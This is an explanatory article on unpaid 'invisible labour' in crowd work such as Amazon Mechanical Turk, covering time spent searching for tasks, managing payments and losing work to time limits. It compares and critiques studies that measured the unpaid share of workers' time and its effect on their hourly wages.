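# Invisible labour in crowd work: unpaid time, payment management and hypervigilance

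## How crowd work is paid and why part of it is invisible

Crowd work consists of small paid tasks that companies, researchers and public bodies offer online to a large, open pool of workers, usually at a fixed price per task. A task may be to type out twenty seconds of speech, or to draw a box around every car in a photograph. The price covers only the task itself, but workers also spend time finding tasks, watching for new ones, checking that they were paid, and doing work that turns out to earn nothing. Researchers call this unpaid activity invisible labour.

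Most of the precise measurements of unpaid time come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon opened in 2005 and named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a chess master inside. More than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up, according to Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Kauffman worked on the site from 2015 and later became an organiser with Turkopticon, a worker-run group that helps workers with the platform's problems. Amazon stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026 and shut the site on 30 September, without giving a specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). These measurements therefore describe a market that no longer exists, and how well they apply to other platforms depends on how much of its design those platforms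 share.

### What crowd workers do for AI

A machine-learning system learns to recognise things from examples that people have labelled. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), a book that follows such workers in the United States and India, gives the example of the camelback couch. A search engine needs at least a few hundred pictures tagged "camelback couch" before it can pick out couches with curved backs. On the Mechanical Turk home page, Amazon offered its workforce for this kind of annotation and for the human feedback that developers use to check and retrain models.

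Krista Pawloski, who began working on the site in 2008 during a maternity leave, describes a range of its jobs in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an essay for In These Times. They included adding keywords to a photograph of a cloud, saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times, and marking brick kilns in satellite images to help trace child labour. Others exposed workers to hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings, to train YouTube's software to moderate videos. Transcription was also common. A newer job is rating a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give answers people prefer.

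Mechanical Turk was one of several crowd work markets. Microsoft ran an internal equivalent called the Universal Human Relevance System, and companies such as CrowdFlower and Clickworker sold access to their own crowds. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*, Amazon tried in 2018 to reposition Mechanical Turk as an annotation tool for AI training. But Pawloski says Amazon had been withdrawing for years while Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific took a growing share of the business.

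### One task, from posting to payment

On Mechanical Turk, whoever posted a task and decided whether to pay for the work was called the requester. The requester wrote the instructions, fixed the reward, set an "allotted time" for finishing, and could restrict the task to workers who met certain conditions, called qualifications. A common one was the approval rate, the percentage of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a task open only to workers with a rate above 95%.

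Workers were not paid for the time they spent finding tasks. The site listed the tasks they qualified for, and they sorted the list, opened descriptions and previewed one task after another. They had to keep searching through the day because attractive tasks did not stay on the list. Gray and Suri write that workers must claim a job "within seconds or lose it to someone else". After each submission the site offered another task of the same sort, which presumably spared people working on a large batch some of the searching.

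Accepting a task started a timer, which kept running while the worker read the instructions and looked up whatever they left out. Neither activity added to the task's price. Justin, a stay-at-home father in Gray and Suri's book, spent "an enormous amount of time on Google" learning what furniture terms meant before he could label a single picture. Because tasks disappeared so fast, many workers accepted several at once and did them in turn. In the logs that Hara and colleagues collected from 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017, 61% of workers held two or more tasks at the same time. The timer ran on all of them, even those the worker had not yet begun.

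Workers could give up an accepted task by returning it, which brought no pay but did not lower their approval rate. Amazon advised workers in its *FAQs* to return anything they could not complete correctly. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) reports that workers usually return a task because it differs from what they expected, for instance by being more complex. If the allotted time ran out before a worker submitted the task, the site offered it to others and the worker was not paid for the time already spent.

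After a worker submitted a task, the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject it. Until then, the worker could only check the dashboard to see what had been approved. Approved rewards appeared among the worker's earnings, but new workers had to wait at least ten days before they could transfer any of the money.

A rejection cancelled the payment and lowered the worker's approval rate, which could shut them out of later tasks. Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, which everyone on the site accepted, requesters promised not to reject work without good cause. However, Amazon declined any responsibility for resolving disputes, so there was nobody to decide whether a cause was good. Workers could write to the requester through a form, but Amazon warned that a reply might take a few days and that some requesters did not read their messages daily. Pawloski recalls that such fights could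 last for hours. The agreement also gave the requester all rights in the work as soon as the worker had performed it, before anyone had decided about the payment.

### Why the unpaid time stays with the worker

Mechanical Turk paid a piece rate, a sum for each approved task however long it took. Under a piece rate, the requester pays the same whether a worker found the task in five seconds or ten minutes, so the requester has no financial reason to make it easy to find or to keep the instructions short.

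Piece rates don't cover time spent searching and checking, but an American employee on piece rates is still entitled to the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and the employer has to make up any shortfall. This rule would have compensated Mechanical Turk's workers for some of their unpaid time, but it didn't apply to them because Amazon's terms made them independent contractors, employees of neither Amazon nor the requester. They also had no claim to holiday pay, sick pay, health insurance or compensation for an injury at work, and the terms made them responsible for complying with any legal limit on their own working hours.

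Unbilled hours are normal in self-employment, but plumbers, for example, can raise their prices until the billed hours pay for the time they spend driving to customers, writing quotations and chasing invoices. On Mechanical Turk the requester set the price, and workers could only accept or refuse it. If enough of them had refused tasks that did not cover their searching time, prices would have had to rise, but that pressure was probably weak because workers were spread over more than 200 countries. Kauffman, who took up the work when an illness made working from home necessary, writes of having had "no meaningful choice", whereas Amazon's defenders have argued that people chose the work freely, low pay included.

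Amazon did not supply data on the lost time through its public programming interface, so Toxtli and colleagues had to write a browser plugin to measure it. Requesters who wanted to pay decently could time the task itself but not know how long workers had spent getting to it.

### What "invisible" means

The term "invisible work" is older than the crowd work platforms. In *Invisible Work*, Kaplan Daniels (1987) started from the everyday notion that work is what you have to do to get paid. That notion leaves out housework and volunteering, and so most of what women did without pay. Kaplan Daniels wanted a wider concept of work, partly so that people would see the effort involved and respect those who make it.

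In *Invisible Labor*, Crain, Cherry and Poster (2016) extended the idea of invisible labour to paid jobs. Their definition, which Toxtli and colleagues adopt, covers "unpaid activities that occur within the context of paid employment". Employers require these activities, openly or implicitly, and workers need to do them to earn an income, keep the job or advance. Yet employers, customers, the law and often the workers themselves overlook or undervalue this work.

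This definition fits crowd work best, though not perfectly. It assumes an employer, which crowd workers formally lack, and nobody ordered them to keep reloading the list of tasks. The definition still applies because it includes work that is required "implicitly". A worker who did not search got no tasks, and one who never looked at the dashboard would not learn of a rejection in time to contest it. These requirements came from the way Amazon and the requesters had set up the market. Anyone who thinks only a boss can impose a requirement will find the term a stretch, but workers spent the time regardless.

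When Hatton (2017) reviewed the literature in *Mechanisms of invisibility*, scholars had applied the term "invisible labour" to so many kinds of work that they no longer agreed on its meaning. Hatton proposed sorting cases by what makes the work invisible, and distinguished cultural, legal and spatial mechanisms. All three apply to crowd work to some degree. The legal mechanism is contractor status, which places the work outside employment law. The spatial mechanism is crowd workers' lack of a common worksite, which Hatton discusses directly, as Gruszka and Böhm (2020) point out in *Out of sight, out of mind?*. The cultural mechanism appears in the old argument, which Kauffman reports from Amazon and its supporters, that Mechanical Turk was never meant to be anybody's full-time job. Casilli (2024) likewise describes how the owners of digital platforms often pass off essential contributions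 as casual activity.

Gray and Suri applied the idea of invisible labour to crowd work in detail, and their book also shows how easy it is to confuse two meanings of the term. They imagine a passenger in Chicago waiting for an Uber. The driver has shaved off his beard, so the selfie he took that morning no longer matches his photo on file, and the software flags his account. In Hyderabad, a woman they call Ayesha, a figure based on workers they had spent time with, compares the two pictures against a countdown and clears him. Ayesha is invisible in the sense that the passenger, like other users of a supposedly automatic service, does not know she exists. Her working time can also be invisible, because if the countdown reaches zero before she clicks, she is not paid for the time she spent looking.

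*Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, a 2024 paper on volunteer and paid programmers, counts labour as invisible when others cannot fully see it, when it lacks proper compensation, or both. For measuring pay, it is better to separate the two conditions, because either can occur without the other. A company could pay image labellers generously for every minute, including waiting time, and still never mention them to its customers. Gruszka and Böhm note that couriers for several food delivery platforms are highly visible in their bright uniforms, but a courier may still wait unpaid between orders. Publicity for the people behind AI does not by itself reduce their unpaid hours. Below, "invisible labour" always means unpaid time.

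### Three measures

Unpaid time lowers a crowd worker's hourly pay. A worker who earns $6 from tasks that take 90 minutes makes $4 an hour, but if the worker also spends 30 minutes searching, checking and writing to requesters, the rate falls to $3 an hour.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid share | Unpaid time divided by paid plus unpaid time | 30 of 120 minutes, or 25% |
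| Task-time wage | Earnings divided by time on paid tasks only | $6 for 1.5 hours, or $4 an hour |
| All-time wage | Earnings divided by paid and unpaid time together | $6 for 2 hours, or $3 an hour |

Any two of them determine the third, since

all-time wage = task-time wage × (1 − unpaid share).

If a quarter of a worker's time is unpaid, their hourly wage is therefore a quarter lower. Toxtli and colleagues put the unpaid share at about a third in their study of 100 workers. The equation holds for one worker over a given period, but not necessarily for the medians of a group, because the worker with the median wage is usually not the one with the median unpaid share.

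Deciding which minutes count as unpaid is harder, and studies do it differently. Hara and colleagues counted three kinds of unpaid work: searching, tasks that requesters rejected, and tasks that workers never submitted. Toxtli and colleagues list more kinds, including dashboard visits, messages to requesters and timeouts, but not rejected work, so time spent on a rejected task would count as paid. Moving those minutes between paid and unpaid time changes the unpaid share and the task-time wage, but not the all-time wage, because earnings and total time stay the same.

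Toxtli and colleagues counted reading instructions and taking breaks as neither paid nor unpaid time, because earlier researchers disagreed about whether these belong to paid work. They preferred to underestimate unpaid time so that nobody could dismiss them as "exaggerated activists". But leaving out any minute of real work makes the all-time wage look higher than it was.

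## How much unpaid time has been measured

Researchers have mostly found that between a quarter and a third of crowd workers' working time is unpaid. The higher figure comes from Toxtli and colleagues, who recorded 100 Mechanical Turk workers completing 40,903 tasks over a week. The lower figure comes from a survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Hara and colleagues collected far more data than either, but their logs are better evidence about wages than about unpaid time.

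### Recording a week of work

The plugin that Toxtli and colleagues wrote ran in the Chrome browser, and workers installed it themselves. It identified which Mechanical Turk page a worker had open and recorded whether the worker was active there, meaning that the page was in front and the worker was moving the mouse, scrolling, clicking or typing. It did not record what anyone typed. Every 30 seconds it fetched the worker's list of accepted tasks, because some tasks ran on outside websites and 96% of the workers at times held several tasks at once. It also read each day's income, including bonuses, from the worker's dashboard.

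The researchers classified unpaid time by the page the worker was on. They counted minutes on the search pages or a requester's profile as hypervigilance, minutes on the earnings page as payment management, and minutes on the message form as a sign that the worker lacked guidance. The count stopped when the worker switched tabs or closed the page. Because the researchers inferred workers' purposes from the pages the plugin recorded, they could misclassify time. For instance, if a worker opened a requester's profile to check whether the requester was honest, they counted that time as watching for new tasks. Such errors affect how unpaid time is divided among the categories, but not the total.

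The team recruited workers through a task on Mechanical Turk and mailing lists of people who had taken part in earlier studies, and paid each of them $10. Of the 100 workers, 45 lived in India, 41 in the United States and 14 elsewhere. Their median age was 30, and 73 were men and 27 women. Before the week began, they estimated how long they spent on unpaid activities, and during the week they could look at graphs of what the plugin had recorded. The researchers asked them to work as normal, but seeing how long they spent searching may well have changed their habits. At the end, the workers gave the plugin's accuracy a median score of 4 out of 5.

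The plugin timed reading instructions and taking breaks, but neither the paid nor the unpaid minutes include them. It covered only Mechanical Turk's own pages, so it missed time workers spent elsewhere, such as in a forum asking whether a requester paid on time.

Toxtli and colleagues' result is a lower bound on unpaid minutes, as they say, but not necessarily on the unpaid share of working time, which also depends on paid minutes. For example, if a worker with 67 paid and 33 unpaid minutes spent ten more minutes reading instructions, the unpaid share would be 30% (33 of 110 minutes) if reading counted as paid work and 39% (43 of 110) if it didn't. Including more activities could therefore raise or lower the published 33%, although including forum time could only raise it.

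### What the plugin recorded

The daily medians were 67 minutes on paid tasks, 33 minutes on unpaid activities, 30 completed tasks and $8.07 in earnings. By these medians, 33% of the time was unpaid, or about 30 minutes for every paid hour.

For the wage, the researchers took each worker and each day separately:

hourly wage on day D = income on day D ÷ hours spent on paid tasks on day D

The median task-time wage for the 100 workers, calculated from these daily wages, was $3.76. Adding the unpaid time to the hours lowered the median to an all-time wage of $2.83.

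Unpaid time varied widely between workers. One spent 5 hours and 31 minutes on unpaid activities in a single day, while others had days with none. The averages for the four kinds of unpaid activity add up to 59 minutes a day, nearly twice the median, so a minority of workers must have lost far more time than the typical one. People who did more paid work also tended to do more unpaid work, but the correlation was weak (0.28 on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match exactly). Unpaid time evidently did not rise in fixed proportion to paid time, as it would if every task took the same effort to find.

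The medians are also somewhat uncertain because the sample had 100 workers. Toxtli and colleagues publish no margins of error, but by a standard rule of thumb, the 95% interval for the median of 100 people runs from the 40th-ranked value to the 60th. Those two values can be some way apart when workers differ this much.

### Differences between groups of workers

The widest gap was between Masters and everyone else. Amazon gave the Masters qualification to workers with a strong record, and Toxtli and colleagues counted as a Master anyone who had completed at least one task that required it. The table shows this comparison and three others. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in unpaid minutes at least this large, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

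| Group | Workers | Paid minutes a day | Unpaid minutes a day | Unpaid share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 21 | 97 | 24 | 19.8% | 0.00 |
| Other workers | 79 | 58 | 43 | 42.5% | |
| United States | 41 | 88 | 27 | 23.4% | 0.07 |
| India | 45 | 42 | 35 | 45.4% | |
| Women | 27 | 62 | 42 | 40.3% | 0.04 |
| Men | 73 | 53 | 28 | 34.5% | |
| Tool users | 79 | 63 | 37 | 37.0% | 0.01 |
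| Others | 21 | 33 | 21 | 38.8% | |

The p-values come from a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all workers by their unpaid minutes and checks whether one group tends to rank higher than another. However, the hourly wage is lowered by the unpaid share of working time, and a group can have more unpaid minutes without having a larger unpaid share. Workers who used tools (software that helps with the work on the site) spent significantly more minutes unpaid than those who did not, 37 against 21, but they also did nearly twice as much paid work, so their unpaid share was almost the same.

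Indian workers spent only eight more unpaid minutes a day than Americans, and the difference was not significant. Their unpaid share was about twice as high (45.4% against 23.4%), mainly because they had less than half as much paid work. Toxtli and colleagues did not test whether the shares themselves differed, so this contrast is weaker evidence than it looks.

The researchers ran seven such tests, and each additional test raises the chance that at least one comes out significant by luck. A common correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.007 here. Only the difference between Masters and other workers is clearly below that threshold.

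It is unclear why Masters lost less time. Toxtli and colleagues suggest that they had more experience or used tools better, but call the result suggestive because there were only 21 Masters. The qualification itself may also have saved them time by giving them access to tasks with less competition. Toxtli and colleagues write in their introduction that Masters spent 23% less time on unpaid work, but the unpaid share of their time was actually 23 percentage points lower. In minutes, they spent 44% less.

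Some of the other groups are too small to support any conclusion. For example, the unpaid share was 80.6% among the five workers in Brazil and 56.9% among the three in Italy.

### Why a third of the time is not a third of the wage

The fall from $3.76 to $2.83 is a fall of 25%, although the unpaid share was 33%. A worker who earned $3.76 per task hour and spent 33% of the time unpaid would end up with

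$3.76 × (1 − 0.33) = $2.52

an hour, which is 31 cents less than the published median. The difference need not be an error, because the equation holds for a single worker and not necessarily for the medians of a group. Three invented workers are enough to show the effect:

| | Task-time wage | Unpaid share | All-time wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | $2.00 | 60% | $0.80 |
| Worker B | $4.00 | 20% | $3.20 |
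| Worker C | $6.00 | 40% | $3.60 |
| Median | $4.00 | 40% | $3.20 |

Multiplying the first two medians gives $4.00 × 0.60 = $2.40, but the median wage is actually $3.20, because the worker in the middle of the wage ranking has a low unpaid share. Something similar may have happened in the real sample, where Masters had high earnings and little unpaid time.

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Half the workers spent at least 33% of their time on unpaid work, and counting that time lowered the median hourly wage by 25%. Saying that unpaid work cut the typical worker's hourly pay by a third confuses the two.

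### Numbers that do not fit together

Other discrepancies in the paper are harder to explain. Before the study week, the workers' median estimate of their unpaid work was two hours a day. Toxtli and colleagues then compared the estimates with what they call the "actual" time, grouping workers by how they felt about the time they spent on unpaid work. The median actual time was 56 minutes among those who thought they spent too little, about an hour and a half in the groups in between, and 2 hours 23 minutes among those who thought they spent far too much. If these were unpaid minutes, the median for all workers could not be 33 minutes.

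The reported error supports the same conclusion. Toxtli and colleagues report that workers overestimated their unpaid time by a median of 14%, which implies an actual time of about 105 minutes for someone who guessed two hours. Paid and unpaid time together came to 100 minutes a day, so the "actual" times may include paid work, but the researchers do not say so. If the true median unpaid time was 33 minutes, workers who guessed two hours overestimated by a factor of nearly four.

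The figures for paid time are also inconsistent. Women spent a median of 62 minutes a day on paid tasks and men 53, but the headline figure for everyone is 67. The median of a whole group always lies between the medians of its two parts, so the overall median should be between 53 and 62. The researchers probably calculated the two sets of medians differently, for example one over working days and the other over workers. With 53 to 62 paid minutes instead of 67, the unpaid share would be 35% to 38%.

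The earnings do not match the wages either. A worker with the median daily earnings of $8.07 and the median of 67 paid minutes would make $7.23 an hour, almost double the median wage of $3.76. Dividing median earnings by median time need not give the median wage, as the three invented workers show, but this gap is large and recurs within the groups. The figures for Masters ($13.80 a day for 97 minutes) work out to $8.54 an hour, and those for the other workers ($5.50 for 58 minutes) to $5.69.

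Toxtli and colleagues write that 86% of the Masters and 57% of the others used tools. That makes about 63 people, but their table lists 79. The 57% looks like a misprint for 77%, which would match the table.

This doesn't overturn the main finding that unpaid time was substantial, but it means the 33% is accurate to within several percentage points at best, and the two wage figures are less certain than reporting them to the cent implies.

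### Wages from 3.8 million logged tasks

Hara and colleagues had a much larger sample but a cruder instrument. They used data from Crowd Workers, a Chrome plugin that people installed to see how much a task paid per hour. It logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, mostly from the end of 2015 to the end of 2016. For each task, it recorded the reward, when the worker accepted the task, and when they submitted or returned it. It did not record mouse movements or keystrokes, so the researchers could not tell whether someone was working or taking a break.

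The median worker had about 128 tasks and six hours of work in the logs, while one worker had 107,432 tasks. To remove automated scripts and forgotten tasks, the researchers dropped the shortest and the longest 5% of submitted tasks, which left about 3.5 million.

They then calculated wages in two ways. The interval method counts the time from acceptance to submission as the working time for a task, and divides each worker's total rewards by the sum of these times. If a worker accepts several tasks at once and does them one after the other, this method counts the same minutes more than once and underestimates the wage. It also ignores the time between submitting one task and accepting the next, which makes the wage too high.

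The clustering method is meant to correct both faults. It joins tasks into one cluster if they overlap or if the gap between them is shorter than a threshold D. The wage for a cluster C is

wage of C = sum of the rewards in C ÷ (last submission in C − first acceptance in C)

and a worker's wage is the average over all their clusters, weighted by the time each one took. Hara and colleagues used D = 0, which joins only overlapping tasks, and D = 1 minute, which also takes in short gaps. They chose one minute because the number of clusters dropped steeply up to that point, from 2.56 million to 635,000, and changed little beyond it.

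Suppose a worker accepts two tasks at 12:00, submits one at 12:04 and the other at 12:08, then accepts a third at 12:08:30 and submits it at 12:12. Each task pays 10 cents.

| Method | Time counted | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 4 + 8 + 3.5 = 15.5 minutes | $1.16 |
| Clusters, D = 0 | 8 + 3.5 = 11.5 minutes | $1.57 |
| Clusters, D = 1 minute | 12 minutes | $1.50 |

The real data follow the same order when one calculates a wage for each worker and takes the median:

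| Method | Median over workers | Median over tasks or clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | $1.77 | $2.54 |
| Clusters, D = 0 | $2.11 | $3.18 |
| Clusters, D = 1 minute | $1.99 | $1.77 |

The typical worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on the method. Only 4.2% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25, and half of those had done twelve tasks or fewer. The medians over tasks are mostly higher because a small number of workers did many well-paid tasks. The figure $1.77 appears in both columns by coincidence.

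The $3.18 has been misread in later work as a typical worker's wage before unpaid time is counted. Hara and colleagues invite that reading in their introduction, where they write that the median rises from $1.77 to $3.18 if one ignores unpaid work. But $1.77 is a median over workers, while $3.18 is a median over clusters, 95% of which consist of a single task. The $3.18 also includes some unpaid work, because it counts returned tasks at a wage of zero. The corresponding median over workers is $2.11.

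Toxtli and colleagues make this mistake when they cite the $3.18 as an average wage without unpaid work and treat its closeness to their own $3.76 as a sign that the two instruments agree. Their task-time wage is 78% higher than the $2.11. Some of that gap comes from the methods, because their plugin counted only active minutes, while Hara and colleagues counted all the time between acceptance and submission and gave returned tasks a wage of zero. The rest could come from the different years or from who volunteered, but nobody can check this because Hara and colleagues did not know which countries their workers lived in.

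The logs are less informative about unpaid time. Hara and colleagues estimated the time between tasks by subtracting the total hours at D = 0 from the total at D = 1 minute, which gave 4,603 hours, or 4.5% of the 103,030 hours at D = 1. But any gap longer than a minute ends the cluster, so if a worker searched for ten minutes before finding a task, none of that time is counted. The 4.5% is therefore a minimum for searching time, and probably far below the true figure. The researchers estimated that returned tasks took up much more of workers' time than the gaps did.

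### What workers told the ILO

The ILO's figures come from questionnaires, which can reach people on several platforms but depend on respondents' memory. Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries in 2015 and 2017 for *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*. The surveys covered Mechanical Turk, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific, where researchers recruit people for academic studies. The 2015 round covered only the first two, so the wage figures for all five come from the roughly 2,000 people who gave usable answers on pay in 2017.

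Respondents reported their typical weekly earnings and how many paid and unpaid hours they worked. Unpaid hours were to include time spent looking for tasks, earning qualifications, looking up requesters in forums, writing to and reviewing requesters, and working on tasks that workers never submitted or that requesters rejected. This definition is broader than that of Toxtli and colleagues, who could not observe forum use and counted rejected tasks as paid. The forums matter because between 28% and 60% of the workers, depending on the platform, had used them or social media to get advice or follow discussions.

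Counting paid hours only, the average wage was $4.43. With the unpaid hours it was $3.31. The medians were lower, $3.00 and $2.16.

Berg and colleagues also report that workers spent 20 minutes on unpaid activities for every hour of paid work. It is easy to read this as a third of their time, but the unpaid minutes come on top of the paid hour:

20 ÷ (60 + 20) = 25%

The ILO survey's weekly hours, 18.6 paid and 6.2 unpaid, confirm that a quarter of working time was unpaid. The survey team's own summary for the economics site VoxEU obscures this by giving 20 unpaid minutes "every hour", which would be 33%, the same share that Toxtli and colleagues found. In fact, per paid hour, the measure the ILO uses, their plugin study found about 30 unpaid minutes and the survey found 20.

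The fall in the average wage was similar on all the platforms:

| Platform, 2017 | Average wage, paid time only | Average wage, all time | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, United States | $8.51 | $6.54 | 23% |
| Mechanical Turk, India | $3.40 | $2.53 | 26% |
| Prolific | $5.45 | $4.26 | 22% |
| Clickworker | $4.49 | $3.19 | 29% |
| Microworkers | $3.00 | $2.15 | 28% |
| CrowdFlower | $2.65 | $1.95 | 26% |
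| All five platforms | $4.43 | $3.31 | 25% |

The fall in the average wage when unpaid time is counted is only a rough stand-in for the unpaid share, but it is good enough to compare American and Indian workers on Mechanical Turk. In the survey, which had more than 200 respondents in each group, counting unpaid time lowered the average wage by 23% for Americans and 26% for Indians. Toxtli and colleagues found an unpaid share in India almost double the American one, based on 45 and 41 workers. The survey does not support a gap of that size. It does show that Americans earned about two and a half times as much per hour, which Berg and colleagues attribute partly to the best-paid tasks often being open only to American workers.

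Questionnaires have their own weakness, because answers from memory can vary by a factor of two, as they did on Prolific. The German metalworkers' union IG Metall ran a smaller survey there and on other platforms between December 2016 and March 2017. Most of the Prolific workers who answered reported spending just over an hour looking for work for every hour they worked, an unpaid share of more than 50%. The ILO's respondents on the same platform, in the same year, reported hours that lowered their average wage by only 22%. The union may have reached more dissatisfied people, or its question may have prompted them to recall every time they had glanced at the site.

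Participants in the plugin study guessed that they did two hours of unpaid work a day, which suggests that workers may exaggerate. If people overstate their paid hours as well, the unpaid share can still be about right, but the hourly wage comes out too low. Yet American survey respondents on Mechanical Turk reported a median all-time wage of $5.63, more than twice the highest median that Hara and colleagues calculated from their workers' logs. Americans made up about three-quarters of the site's workforce in 2017, so the mix of countries is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

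### Measurements since 2021

Most of the newer figures come from surveys of online work in general, not only crowd work. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook 2021* reports that people on web-based platforms worked 27 hours in a typical week, about eight of them unpaid. The ILO describes this as about a third, but eight of 27 hours is 30%. On freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients hire people for longer projects, workers spent 23 unpaid minutes per paid hour, or 28% of their time. For crowd work, the figure was again 20 minutes, or 25%. Since the weekly hours also match those of Berg and colleagues, the ILO probably used the same survey, so its report should not count as independent confirmation of theirs.

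Workers in developing countries reported nine unpaid hours out of 32 (28%), and those in developed countries five out of 20 (25%). This is another sign that the unpaid share varies less between richer and poorer countries than the plugin study suggested. WageIndicator has put online slides by Uma Rani, who co-authored the 2018 survey, that give an average of eight unpaid hours a week, or about 28% of working time.

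KU Leuven, a Belgian university, is funding a larger attempt. WageIndicator's *Unpaid Work in the Platform Economy* describes a survey for 45 countries on how often platform workers do unpaid work and how long it takes them. Its main question is whether people who do more of it earn less. *Codebook WageIndicator Survey Unpaid Work in Platforms* (Tijdens, Tonella and colleagues, 2025) also covers wages and unpaid housework. Data collection began in January 2025 and runs until December 2028. The data set's entry, WageIndicator's *Survey Unpaid Work in the Platform Economy*, still leaves the number of responses blank, so there is no unpaid share to compare with other studies yet.

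The design limits what the answers can show about crowd work. Its examples of unpaid work include commuting and buying materials, so couriers and drivers will be among the respondents, and analysts will have to separate them from people who label images at home. The foundation also recruits through social media and its own pages about platform work, where people with a grievance about unpaid hours are probably easier to find than people without one. An earlier KU Leuven project used working-time diaries instead, and an article in Social Europe reports that on the freelance platforms Upwork and Malt the unpaid labour was mostly time rather than fees.

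In May 2026 Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, published *Online platform work in the European Union*, a survey of 3,830 online platform workers in 15 member states. The survey covers working conditions in general and, like the ILO's figures, relies on workers' own reports.

Nobody can repeat the plugin study on Mechanical Turk now that Amazon has closed the platform. Toxtli and colleagues published the code, and they write that adapting it to another platform mainly means changing the list that links each page to an activity. A similar study on a site that now supplies AI training data would be more informative than another questionnaire, because it would record time as it passes.

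### The studies side by side

The shares below are not measurements of one quantity, since each team counted different activities on different platforms.

| Study | Method and sample | What counted as unpaid | Unpaid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues | Logged acceptance and submission times; 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers, 2014–2017 | Returned tasks, rejected tasks, gaps of under a minute between tasks | No overall figure; the short gaps alone made up 4.5% of working time |
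| Berg and colleagues | Questionnaire; about 2,000 workers on five platforms, 2017 | Searching, qualifying, forums, messages, reviews, rejected and unsubmitted tasks | 25% |
| IG Metall's survey | Questionnaire; Prolific workers, 2016–2017 | Looking for work | Just over 50% |
| Toxtli and colleagues | Logged active minutes; 100 Mechanical Turk workers for one week, published 2021 | Searching, watching requesters, checking pay, messages, returned and expired tasks | 33% (35–38% with the lower paid minutes in the group figures) |
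| ILO, freelance platforms | Questionnaire, published 2021 | Unpaid hours in a typical week | 28% |

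## Managing payments: checking earnings and losing them to time limits

In the week that Toxtli and colleagues recorded, payments had the highest daily median of any kind of unpaid work, 13 minutes. Hypervigilance followed with 11 minutes, and "lack of guidance", which is mostly time on tasks that workers later returned, with 6. The payments category combines two ways of checking earnings with one way of losing them:

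| Activity | Workers who did it | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on tasks that timed out | 37% | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Viewing the dashboard | 97% | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| Viewing the earnings page | 85% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The 4.5 minutes for timeouts must be a median over only the 37 workers who had timeouts. The median over all 100 workers would be zero, because most of them had none.

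### How workers run out of time

Amazon said the allotted time was a way to get work done "in a reasonable time period". Without a limit, a worker could accept a task, leave it unfinished and delay the requester for days.

Workers who held several tasks, however, could run out of time on some of them because all the timers ran at once. For example, a worker might accept five tasks at 12:00, each with an allotted time of 30 minutes and each needing 8 minutes of work. The worker submits the first three at 12:08, 12:16 and 12:24, and is six minutes into the fourth when it expires, along with the untouched fifth. The worker earns three rewards and is not paid for the six minutes spent on the fourth task.

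The plugin would have counted those six minutes but nothing for the fifth task. It recorded a timeout only if the worker had used the mouse or keyboard on the task and no payment for it appeared on the dashboard. The timeouts in the table therefore represent tasks that workers spent time on without being paid.

There is little evidence that queues cause timeouts. Toxtli and colleagues found in the logs that the workers who lost the most time, those above the 95th percentile, tended to accept many tasks within a short period. This group had at most five people, and the paper does not explain how the other workers lost their time. Some time limits may have been too short even for a single task, since Berg and colleagues say requesters commonly underestimate how long their tasks take. Technical failures are another possible cause. A Clickworker user told the ILO's interviewers that something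 went wrong halfway through about one job in eight or ten, such as a lost connection or a page that did not load, and that the work was then lost and unpaid.

Toxtli and colleagues propose software that learns from workers' logs how long a task takes and recommends a much longer limit to the requester. In the example, 45 minutes would have been enough for all five tasks. But longer limits might increase searching even as they reduce timeouts, because they would make it more rewarding to hold tasks in reserve, which would leave fewer on the list for everyone else.

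### Did payments really take the most time?

Work lost to a time limit does not belong under managing payments, because the worker does exactly what they would do on a task that pays. Toxtli and colleagues put returned tasks, the closest parallel, under lack of guidance. Without timeouts, the payments category would include only the time spent looking at two pages, which for most workers was a few minutes a day. Hypervigilance would then come first by a wide margin.

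The ranking also depends on the average:

| Category | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 13 | 14 |
| Hypervigilance | 11 | 28 |
| Lack of guidance | 6 | 16 |

The median describes the worker in the middle, while the mean reflects the total time spent by all workers. Together, the 100 workers spent about 2,800 minutes a day on hypervigilance and 1,400 on managing payments, which ranks third by total time, behind hypervigilance and lack of guidance. The median time for managing payments was only two minutes longer than for hypervigilance, and Toxtli and colleagues report no test of whether a gap that small could be due to chance.

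The mean of 32.3 minutes for timeouts is probably wrong. If it is an average over all 100 workers, the three payments activities add up to 43.8 minutes, but the mean for the whole category is 14. If it covers only the workers who had timeouts, the sum is

0.37 × 32.3 + 0.97 × 10.6 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 23.0 minutes,

which is still far too high. In the other two categories, simply adding up the activity means gives 26.1 and 15.2 minutes, close to the published 28 and 16.

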